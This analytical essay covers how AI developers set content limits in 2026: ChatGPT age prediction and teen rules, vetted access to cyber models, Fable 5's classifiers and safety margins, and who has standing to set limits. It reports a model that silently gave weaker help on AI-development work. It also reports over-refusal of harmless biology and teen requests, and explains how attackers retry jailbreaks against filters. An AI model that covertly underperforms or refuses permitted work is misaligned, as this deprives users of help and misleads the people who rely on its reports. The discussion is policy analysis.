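Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper. OpenAI does not appear to have launched the feature by early December. The company's usage policy has no general ban on erotica, so the restriction on adults comes from the model and its filters rather than from the published rules for users.

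### How ChatGPT guesses a user's age

OpenAI began using age prediction on ChatGPT in January 2026. A model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals the model uses, such as how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use and the age the user gave. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage rules.

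The age prediction can change, so an adult who has used ChatGPT for years may receive an email saying that the account has moved to the teenage version. The user can appeal through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days and tells OpenAI the user's date of birth or an estimate of their age. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and OpenAI stops predicting that user's age.

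Neither document gives an error rate, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the system had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and the *Financial Times* put the error rate in internal tests at about 10%. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports OpenAI's response that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

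These two percentages may measure different things. The Next Web takes the 10% to mean that the system misclassifies one in ten users of all ages. That average is a poor measure of how well the system protects minors. About 100 million minors reportedly use ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users. A system that classified everyone as an adult would therefore miss every minor but be wrong about only roughly 10% of users.

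This example shows what lower error rates would mean at this scale. Suppose ChatGPT has exactly 1 billion users, including 100 million minors, and OpenAI can choose between two settings for its age check. The error rates below are made up.

| Setting | Minors it classes as adults | Adults it classes as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2%, or 2 million | 2%, or 18 million |
| Cautious | 0.5%, or 500,000 | 10%, or 90 million |

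Even with an age check that is right 98% of the time, two million minors get the adult rules. The cautious setting cuts that number by three-quarters but puts 72 million more adults in the teenage version. Adults then make up almost half of the people in that version (90 million out of 189.5 million), because there are far more adults than minors overall. If a third of those adults appeal, 30 million people have to show their face or an identity document to Persona.

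At the reported rate of 12%, the adult rules would have applied to about 12 million minors. Not all of them would have asked for erotica, but OpenAI could not have told them apart from adults.

OpenAI could have avoided most of this by allowing erotica only for users who had proved their age. Reports differ on whether it planned to do so. It had promised the feature to "verified" adults, and Fortune (2025) reported that adults would be able to prove their age to unlock it. The Next Web says that OpenAI relied on age prediction rather than firm identity checks. Firm checks would have kept more children out, though a teenager could still have borrowed a parent's account. They would also have required every adult who wanted erotica to identify themselves to a company that checks documents.

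### Tighter rules for teenagers

While OpenAI was planning looser rules for adults, parents were suing it for being too lax with their children. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. One complaint alleges that the chatbot became the user's "friend and confidante" and then an unlicensed therapist, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

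These are allegations, but they show that the families mostly blame long, intimate conversations rather than explicit content. A filter that catches only sexual or violent words would not address their complaints. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has also opened an inquiry into how chatbots affect children and teenagers.

Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters, had faced similar lawsuits since 2024. In October 2025, the same month as Altman's announcement, it said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI preferred to keep teenagers as users and restrict what ChatGPT gives them. In July 2026 it argued that keeping teenagers away from AI until adulthood would be like telling an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they turned 18. Teenagers do use ChatGPT to study, but OpenAI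 also has a commercial interest in keeping them as users.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the age prediction system judges to be under 18. It limits content about self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sex, and includes tools that guide students through their homework. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also bars the model from talking romantically, hinting that it is conscious or has feelings, and encouraging teenagers to depend on it emotionally.

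The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media organisation Common Sense Media, had already tested ChatGPT with teenagers' accounts in July and early August, and it repeated the same prompts after the launch, using more than 4,000 in total. In October, its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay, but in conversations about mental health it failed to refer the user to help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. It also still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person.

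Repeating the same prompts makes this better evidence than a single round of tests, though OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between rounds as well as adding the new rules. The Institute gets some of its funding from AI companies, including some whose products it tests. That could bias its results, but it gives the Institute no obvious reason to be harsher on OpenAI than the evidence deserves.

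The tests also exposed a weakness in the age check. The testers registered some accounts as adults and used them over many days. ChatGPT never moved these accounts to the teenage version, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Test accounts may lack some of the signals found in real teenagers' accounts, such as months of use after school, but a user's statement that they are 13 is about the clearest signal possible. Three weeks after the assessment, OpenAI said it had strengthened the system, which now keeps checking for new signals.

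### Limits on weapons information and past attacks

OpenAI made that statement on 30 October, when it announced new limits on information about violence. Some of these limits apply only to teenagers and others apply to everyone (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*).

| Request or behaviour | Teenage accounts | Adult accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Practical information about weapons or security systems | ChatGPT withholds it, even if the question looks harmless | The new limit does not apply |
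| Details of how someone carried out a past mass attack | ChatGPT gives less, and will not reconstruct the attack | The same |
| Signs of a fixation on violence | ChatGPT may end the chat; after several, OpenAI may pause the account | The same |

OpenAI openly accepts over-refusal in its rule on weapons. A 16-year-old who asks for help with a physics project on how burglar alarms work will get less help, even though nothing suggests a bad purpose. OpenAI seems to have decided that, for teenagers, answering a harmful request is so much worse than refusing a harmless one that it is not worth trying to tell them apart.

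OpenAI wrote that the limits in its rule on past attacks apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) had described training ChatGPT to distinguish threats from fictional, historical or political talk about violence. Under that approach, a historian of terrorism could expect help with a detailed account of an attack. The new rule still lets the historian ask how the attack affected the victims or what warning signs people missed, but not how the attacker got the weapons.

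OpenAI also withholds these details even when they are available elsewhere online, so it rejects the argument from availability here. The argument for withholding them is that a chatbot can gather and compare scattered facts in seconds, and that somebody planning an attack can easily claim to be a novelist. But a determined attacker can still find the same facts with a search engine, and every honest researcher loses some time. How much harm the rule prevents depends on how many would-be attackers would give up when ChatGPT refused. OpenAI has not published an estimate, and the report on violence prevention that it plans to issue in early 2027 would be a good place for one.

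### Objections to sorting users by age

Privacy is the most general objection, because the age-prediction system has to examine adults to find the children. It uses when people are on ChatGPT and what they talk about, and many users tell a chatbot things they would not tell a friend. Adults who do not want OpenAI to estimate their age can verify it through Persona, if that option is available for their account, but they then have to give another company an image of their face or an identity document. They can also object by email, but OpenAI does not promise on its help page that this will stop the prediction.

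Before it built the system, OpenAI acknowledged in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these principles conflict. Supporters of prediction can fairly add that it is less intrusive than demanding identity documents from everyone, and that deleting selfies after a week limits the damage from a leak. But prediction is also less accurate, as the invented example shows, because a developer that collects less information about its users will put more of them in the wrong group.

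People who care most about adults' autonomy complain that Altman did not keep his promise to treat adults like adults. A year after he made it, adults could not get erotica from ChatGPT, could no longer get some information about past attacks, and could be put in the teenage version because of the times of day they used it. Adults put there by mistake can appeal in a few minutes if they have a camera or a valid document and trust Persona with their data. The lack of an adult mode takes away much less freedom than a legal ban would, since other companies sell erotic chatbots.

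Other critics think the adult rules are too loose. The technology writer Mike Elgan argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) that by stopping ChatGPT from suggesting to a 17-year-old that it has feelings, OpenAI has in effect admitted that it could do the same for a 40-year-old. He thinks it chooses not to because the behaviour is profitable. OpenAI's own advisers also worried about dependence when they opposed erotica for adults.

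OpenAI justifies special rules for teenagers by citing research on how they differ from adults in judging risk, controlling impulses and responding to peers. Societies also let adults take risks that they forbid to children, such as drinking alcohol. This defence works well for an adult who knowingly enjoys flirting with a chatbot, but less well for someone lonely or ill who becomes attached without meaning to, because being an adult does not prevent that.

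There is little evidence on how many adults are at risk. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a 2025 survey by a counselling firm in which nearly a third of 1,012 Americans said they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. That seems very high, and it does not show how many of them were worse off for it. OpenAI could find out more by giving some adult volunteers the teenage rules on romantic language and emotional dependence, leaving the rest with the ordinary version, and comparing the two groups' loneliness and hours of use after six months. If the group with the teenage rules did clearly better, limiting those rules to teenagers would be hard to defend, but if both groups did equally well, Elgan's case for extending the rules to adults would be much weaker.

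## Access for vetted users: Mythos, GPT-5.5-Cyber and Fable 5

A user's age does not help a developer tell whether someone asking for hacking help is a criminal or a security engineer. Both look for vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an outsider steal data or take over a machine, and either might ask a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code", an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

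Under vetted access, the developer tries to tell legitimate users from malicious ones by checking who they are and what work they do before it relaxes its limits. But applicants can lie, and thieves can take over approved accounts.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published by Anthropic, reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The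 programs' maintainers had fixed both flaws by the time of the announcement.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called this arrangement Project Glasswing and offered the participants up to $100 million of free use.

Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon. It treated this as a reason to wait, because defenders could use the time to repair software before attackers had similar tools. In the argument from availability, the same expectation is a reason to release a model now.

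The head start was short, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks later, with filters against misuse. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, too few attempts to show which is better. No earlier model had completed it.

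Two weeks is very little time to fix thousands of flaws, though many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. In June Anthropic wrote that finding vulnerabilities now took less time than verifying, reporting and fixing them, which people had to do. A longer delay would therefore have helped only if the organisations fixing the flaws had enough staff to use the extra time.

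### OpenAI's cyber models

Sam Altman reportedly dismissed Anthropic's restriction as "fear-based marketing". Researchers had made a similar accusation against OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2. The charge is hard to refute, since a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is. But the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg were real, so Anthropic did not invent the danger.

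On 30 April Altman confirmed that OpenAI would offer its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, first "to critical cyber defenders" (*After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*). OpenAI opened the limited preview on 7 May to people responsible for securing critical infrastructure, and from then on offered three levels of access.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the three levels of access differ. In one example, a user asks for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, for a publicly known vulnerability. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers a tool that checks whether a system has the flaw. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit to test whether a repair works, but it will not run the exploit against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber will run it against a live system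 for users whom OpenAI has checked more thoroughly. At every level, OpenAI tries to block password theft and attacks on other people's systems.

OpenAI trained this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. OpenAI was therefore restricting access to a more permissive model, whereas Anthropic had restricted access to a more capable one.

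### A spreading norm or a shared risk

OpenAI criticised limiting access to vetted users and then did something similar within weeks, which looks like a norm spreading from one company to its closest rival. The blogger Willison (2026) called an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, the company's "answer to Claude Mythos". OpenAI announced that model on 14 April, a week after Mythos Preview, and offered it only to vetted users.

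OpenAI had already started its Trusted Access programme on 5 February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and was inviting some security teams to apply for more permissive models. Both companies reported a higher level of risk that week, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "high" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could find unknown flaws in software already in use.

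OpenAI's reasoning in February also fits poorly with a social norm, because people follow a norm only if they expect enough others to follow it too. OpenAI wrote that other developers would soon make many models with strong hacking skills widely available, some with open weights. It restricted its own models even though it did not expect everyone else to restrict theirs.

So a shared risk probably explains why vetted access began at both companies. Money may also have contributed, because a vetted programme lets a developer sell abilities it would otherwise have to withhold. Anthropic did try to spread its practice by inviting other AI companies to help set industry standards. Better evidence of a norm would be a third developer that vetted its users even though its own tests had found little danger, because it feared its peers would call it reckless. If one of the two companies dropped its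 checks and the other carried on as before, that would be evidence against a norm.

### Choosing who is protected

Developers that vet users also choose which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. On 2 June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

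How much an organization loses by not having access depends on the software it uses. Suppose two hospitals use the same operating system and only one has access to Mythos Preview. If Microsoft uses the model to find and repair a flaw in that system, both hospitals are safer once they install the update. But each hospital also has its own booking system and network settings, and only the one with access can use the model to check those. An attacker with a similar model would do better to attack the hospital without access.

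Anthropic's choice of first partners is easier to defend than critics suggest, because companies that maintain shared software protect the most people with each fix. Including companies that sell security is harder to defend. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got the model in April, and a small competitor without it may lose customers even if its staff are just as good.

OpenAI raised the same objection on 14 April in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), writing that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred identity checks and published criteria, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Anthropic's programme had about 50 organisations at the time. Published criteria are fairer than lobbying because anyone can see what they have to prove. But OpenAI still writes the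 criteria, and three weeks later it chose a small group for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing.

### Fable 5's wide safety margin

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and it went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 has safety classifiers that flag requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. When a request is flagged, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

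Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate varied widely between users. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, so a biologist could pay for the new model and rarely get an answer from it, while a lawyer might never notice the classifiers.

Anthropic knew that many of the blocked requests were harmless. It had set the classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. A wide margin catches more harmful requests that look almost innocent. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), because a user who fools the classifier slightly will usually reach only the probably harmless requests inside the margin.

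Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much wider than any earlier model's. It accepted the extra mistakes in order to release the model's other abilities quickly. Before the launch, it paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

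### Hidden limits on AI development

Within hours of the release, developers were angry about a different safeguard. In Fable 5's system card, the technical report published with the model, Anthropic disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with some work on building advanced AI models. The classifiers for hacking and biology notified the user, but this safeguard did not. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and believes this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent limit of this kind.

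Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called the practice "appalling", according to the newsletter article *Grounded*. Anthropic apologised within two days and called the hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place.

If Anthropic's estimate was right, the safeguard would have weakened 300 answers in every million. Far more people had reason to complain than would have received those answers. An open refusal affects only the person refused, but when a model may be giving worse answers without notice, every AI researcher who gets a poor answer has to wonder whether the safeguard weakened it or the model is bad at the task. Researchers who compare models would have the same problem.

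Anthropic had a reason for hiding the limit, since a rival who gets a notice learns which requests trigger the safeguard and can reword them. But the same drawback applies to the classifiers for hacking, where Anthropic gave notice from the start.

The apology suggests Anthropic thought its users were entitled to know about the limit. It stopped concealing the limit but kept it, even though many users disliked it, so it apparently considered the secrecy harder to defend. Announcing restrictions could become a norm for developers, whatever people think a model should refuse.

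### The order of 12 June and the return of Fable 5

The United States government concluded that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak, even as developers were complaining that the model was too restrictive. The government had learned of a report by outside researchers describing a weakness in one of the safeguards. On 12 June it applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model, whether they were in the United States or abroad. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Grounded*.

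The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone three days after releasing them. Its older models stayed available.

The suspension also ended the vetted defenders' access to Mythos 5. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore access for about 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

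Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the weakness mattered little. In the company's tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the results that the researchers obtained from Fable 5. If so, the weakness added almost no risk. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it named the models it tested, so others could check the claim. It also reported that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

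The government had less information on 12 June, when it knew that a safeguard had failed on one of the strongest hacking models but may not have known how much else would fail. A pause of a few weeks can be a reasonable response to such uncertainty, and it was possible only because Anthropic ran the model on its own service. It is harder to see why vetted defenders had to lose Mythos 5, since Anthropic had already lifted the model's cyber safeguards for them.

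The government's treatment of OpenAI also casts doubt on the idea that hacking ability alone prompted the order. During the suspension, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* reports that the new version scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, yet no order followed. OpenAI offered its model only to vetted users, which might explain why the government treated it differently from Fable 5, but not from Mythos 5. Axios also mentions reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration contributed to the controls. Soon afterwards, the government did ask OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to around 20 approved organisations. OpenAI agreed but said it did not want this to become usual.

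To end the suspension, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier, which stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Some of the programmers who had complained about Fable 5's limits in its first week found it more restrictive when it came back. The government, which could keep the whole product off the market, got a larger concession than the programmers, who could cancel their subscriptions.

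Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft asks four things about a jailbreak:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work is needed to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

A jailbreak that gives no advantage over older models would get a low score on the first point. A government could use such a scale to say in advance how severe a weakness must be before it orders a suspension. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that makes such orders rare, so it matters who agrees on the scores.

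### What a stricter filter costs

Anthropic has not published error rates for the two classifiers, so this example uses invented numbers to show the possible downside of a stricter filter. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and the developer can choose between two filters.

| Invented example | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed, out of 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
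| Harmless requests blocked, out of 999,000 | 9,990 (1%) | 49,950 (5%) |
| Harmless share of all blocked requests | 91% | 98% |

Filter B stops 40 more harmful requests than filter A but also blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or 999 for each extra harmful request stopped (39,960 ÷ 40). The ratio is this high because harmful requests are rare. If only 100 of the million requests were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, filter B would block 9,999 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stopped.

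Filter B is worth choosing if

*average harm from an extra missed request > 999 × average cost of blocking a harmless one.*

A blocked user may lose little if a weaker model answers instead. If a block wastes 50 cents of the user's time, filter B is worthwhile when the 40 requests would have done more than about $500 of harm each, on average. Help with a clumsy phishing email probably does less harm than that, and help with a virus could do far more. A request with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a trillion-dollar epidemic has an expected harm of $1 million, so a margin that would be absurd for phishing can be sensible for biology.

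This comparison counts only marginal risk as harm, and by Anthropic's own account the weakness reported in June added almost none. As a defence against that weakness, the stricter classifier may therefore not have been worth its drawbacks for the public, though it helped Anthropic greatly by getting its product back.

Blocking a harmless request can also cost far more than 50 cents. Suppose one in 1,000 of the extra requests that filter B blocks would have led a defender to a flaw that criminals later use. Filter B would then leave about 40 such flaws unrepaired, as many as the extra harmful requests it stops.

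Attackers can also try again. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten gets past filter A at least once about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and past filter B about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). With enough attempts, they will get past either. A strict filter is therefore much more useful if the developer notices repeated attempts and closes the account, which is one reason Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic records for 30 days.

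Vetted access can reduce the number of harmless requests blocked without a better filter. Suppose security professionals send 80% of the extra harmless requests that filter B blocks, and the developer verifies all of these professionals and exempts them from the filter. The number of extra harmless requests blocked falls from 39,960 to 7,992, so filter B blocks about 200 of them for each extra harmful request it stops, instead of 999. This holds only if no attacker passes the check and verification is quick enough that the professionals complete it.

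### Narrower filters after July

Anthropic began to narrow Fable 5's safeguards five weeks after the model returned. On 7 August, it announced that requests about biology now went to a weaker model about 85% less often (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now help users with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to Claude Opus 5.

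The size of the fall shows how wide the first margin was. If all the requests Anthropic stopped blocking were harmless, then at least 85% of those it had been blocking were harmless. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on dangerous research, but did not say how often it misses harmful requests, so it is unclear whether it misses more than the old one. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change came from a better classifier and how much from a looser threshold.

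The next version loosened the limits on hacking. Within four months of Fable 5's release, Anthropic let everyone use the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. It had at first reserved such searches for vetted users, and in June its classifiers had blocked them as ambiguous. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could now expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of that drop came from the change in what was allowed rather than from greater accuracy.

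### Vetted access in late 2026

On 6 October Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access for security work with three, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Level | Who can apply | What it allows | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | None by default | Two days |
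| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

This answers part of the criticism about kingmakers. An independent researcher with a passport and a phone camera can apply for the lowest level. A small testing company can qualify for the middle one with a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and proof of recent work. Anthropic had also announced in August, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, that it would offer those capabilities through existing security products. A hospital that cannot get access itself may be able to buy one of these products, although that also strengthens the companies that sell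 them.

Members of Project Glasswing keep some of their advantage from April. They move into Specialized Access automatically, whereas a new applicant has to show what it cannot do with Red Team Access, and even operating critical infrastructure is not enough by itself. Anthropic reviews applications for this level together with the US government. It can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic's instructions mention no appeal to anyone outside the company. If Anthropic published how many applicants it rejects, from which countries and for what reasons, outsiders could judge whether the criteria favour large American companies.

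Nationality has affected access. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only organisations in the United States could use it, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit foreign partners. A separate programme for life scientists, also developed with the US government, had enrolled only its first participants. Biologists outside it could still get help from Anthropic's Opus models, but not from Fable.

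Vetted users now have Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI also has a newer cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber. Developers charge by the token, a unit of text, and Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did in April, so price excludes fewer defenders.

Models that anyone can use now have the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. With its safeguards switched off, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% on a test of hacking scenarios, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. The public version has the same skills behind its filters. In April, an attacker who wanted Anthropic's strongest hacking model would have had to get into one of about 50 organisations or steal the model, but by December a serious jailbreak could be enough.

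## Who has the standing to set the boundary

In April 2026 Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview, and in June the US government's export controls made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone for almost three weeks. Anthropic had the power to set its limit because it ran the model on its own computers, and the government had that power because it could punish a company that disobeyed.

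Having that power does not give someone the standing to use it. Someone has standing to set a limit if the people it affects have good reason to accept the decision even when they would have decided differently. A spectator who runs onto the pitch can stop a football match, but the players have reason to accept only the referee's decision to stop it, because both teams agreed to the rules before kick-off and the referee gains nothing from either result. It is hard to find anyone in a similar position for AI outputs.

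| Candidate | Argument for it | Main objection | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | It knows the model best and can correct a mistake within hours | Nobody elected it, and it profits from the result | OpenAI's limit on details of past mass attacks |
| The user | Adults can judge for themselves what to read and make | Other people may suffer the harm | OpenAI's abandoned plan for erotica |
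| A sample of the public | It can represent the people whom the outputs affect | Whoever runs the survey picks the questions and decides what to do with the answers | OpenAI's 2025 survey on its Model Spec |
| The legislature | Voters can remove its members, and its rules are public | It is slow, and a majority can silence a minority | The EU ban on nudification tools |
| The executive | It acts quickly and has secret intelligence | It can act in private, and favour some companies over others | The request to limit GPT-5.6 |

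Somebody has to decide what a model will do at launch, and usually only the developer knows enough to decide well. If customers can easily switch to a competitor with different rules, those who stay have some reason to accept the developer's choices. This reasoning doesn't apply to the women in Grok's pictures, who never asked to be part of the product. Customers also can't make an informed choice if the developer hides the limit, as Anthropic did when it weakened Fable 5's help with AI development.

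The case for leaving the decision to users rests on trust in adults. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, quote Sam Altman telling a US Senate hearing that OpenAI wanted to trust adults "to be responsible with the tool". They object that this lets companies shift the blame, as when a company designs a chatbot to sound confident or affectionate, then adds a disclaimer telling people to check its facts or remember that it is not a person. Maitra and colleagues also argue that public attention is limited, so arguments about how individuals behave crowd out arguments about regulation.

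Their objection is more about who should answer for harm than who should choose. A developer could let adults turn on crude jokes and still take responsibility for how it designed the chatbot. But some choices affect other people, and a user has no standing to decide for a stranger in a photograph.

Legislatures have the best claim to speak for a whole country, at least where elections are free, but they cannot foresee every choice a developer will face. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the legal research institute LawAI, discusses the same problem for AI systems that the government uses. It proposes that Congress prohibit AI in certain sensitive government work, such as criminal investigations, and then vote on each exception the president requests. The article concedes that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, and suggests giving it its own technical research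 office.

Part of this reasoning applies to chatbots, because legislators can judge a specific system more easily than they can write rules for every future one. But developers release new models every few weeks, far too often for legislators to vote on each one. A legislature is better suited to settling a few serious questions, such as whether anyone may sell a tool that makes fake nude images of strangers.

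The executive branch can respond within days and may know about threats it cannot reveal. But it can also reverse its policies as soon as a new president takes office, and the order against "woke AI" shows that it may use its buying power to favour one side's idea of neutrality.

### What developers learned by asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants used a website called Polis to write 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "public constitution" and trained a model on it.

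About half the ideas in the public's version matched Anthropic's own, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's rules, and was about as good at language and mathematics. One lasting change followed in 2024, when Anthropic added a principle on disability rights to the constitution it used for Claude 3.

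Participants were split on whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty, and Anthropic left such statements out of the document. That was a sensible way to write something most people could support, but the method therefore offers the least guidance on requests that people disagree over, where it matters most who has the standing to set the boundary.

OpenAI's later exercise covered more countries. For *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where values differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec.

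OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, a typical participant disagreed with the model on about one of the six pairs for each prompt, while two random rankings would disagree on three on average. The public could agree with the written rules less than 80% of the time, because GPT-5 had already learned from human preferences and may have interpreted vague rules in the way people like.

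Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and admitting uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Critics already accuse developers of censorship or carelessness on most of these subjects.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed rules with an automated search and with a researcher who read participants' explanations. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated search had missed. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals for the next version of the Model Spec, deferred others and rejected the rest. It was less willing to change higher-ranking rules, especially the top-level ones that customers and users cannot override.

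OpenAI also held back because participants had judged each answer in isolation. Someone who ranks an erotic story highly has not had to consider children's safety or emotional dependence, concerns that OpenAI's wellbeing advisers raised against adult mode five months later. A persuasive political message may seem harmless until a campaign orders a million versions of it. This is a good reason to distrust the rankings on those subjects, but OpenAI could have explained the trade-offs to participants and asked them again. Citizens' assemblies work this way, giving randomly chosen people several days to hear evidence before they vote.

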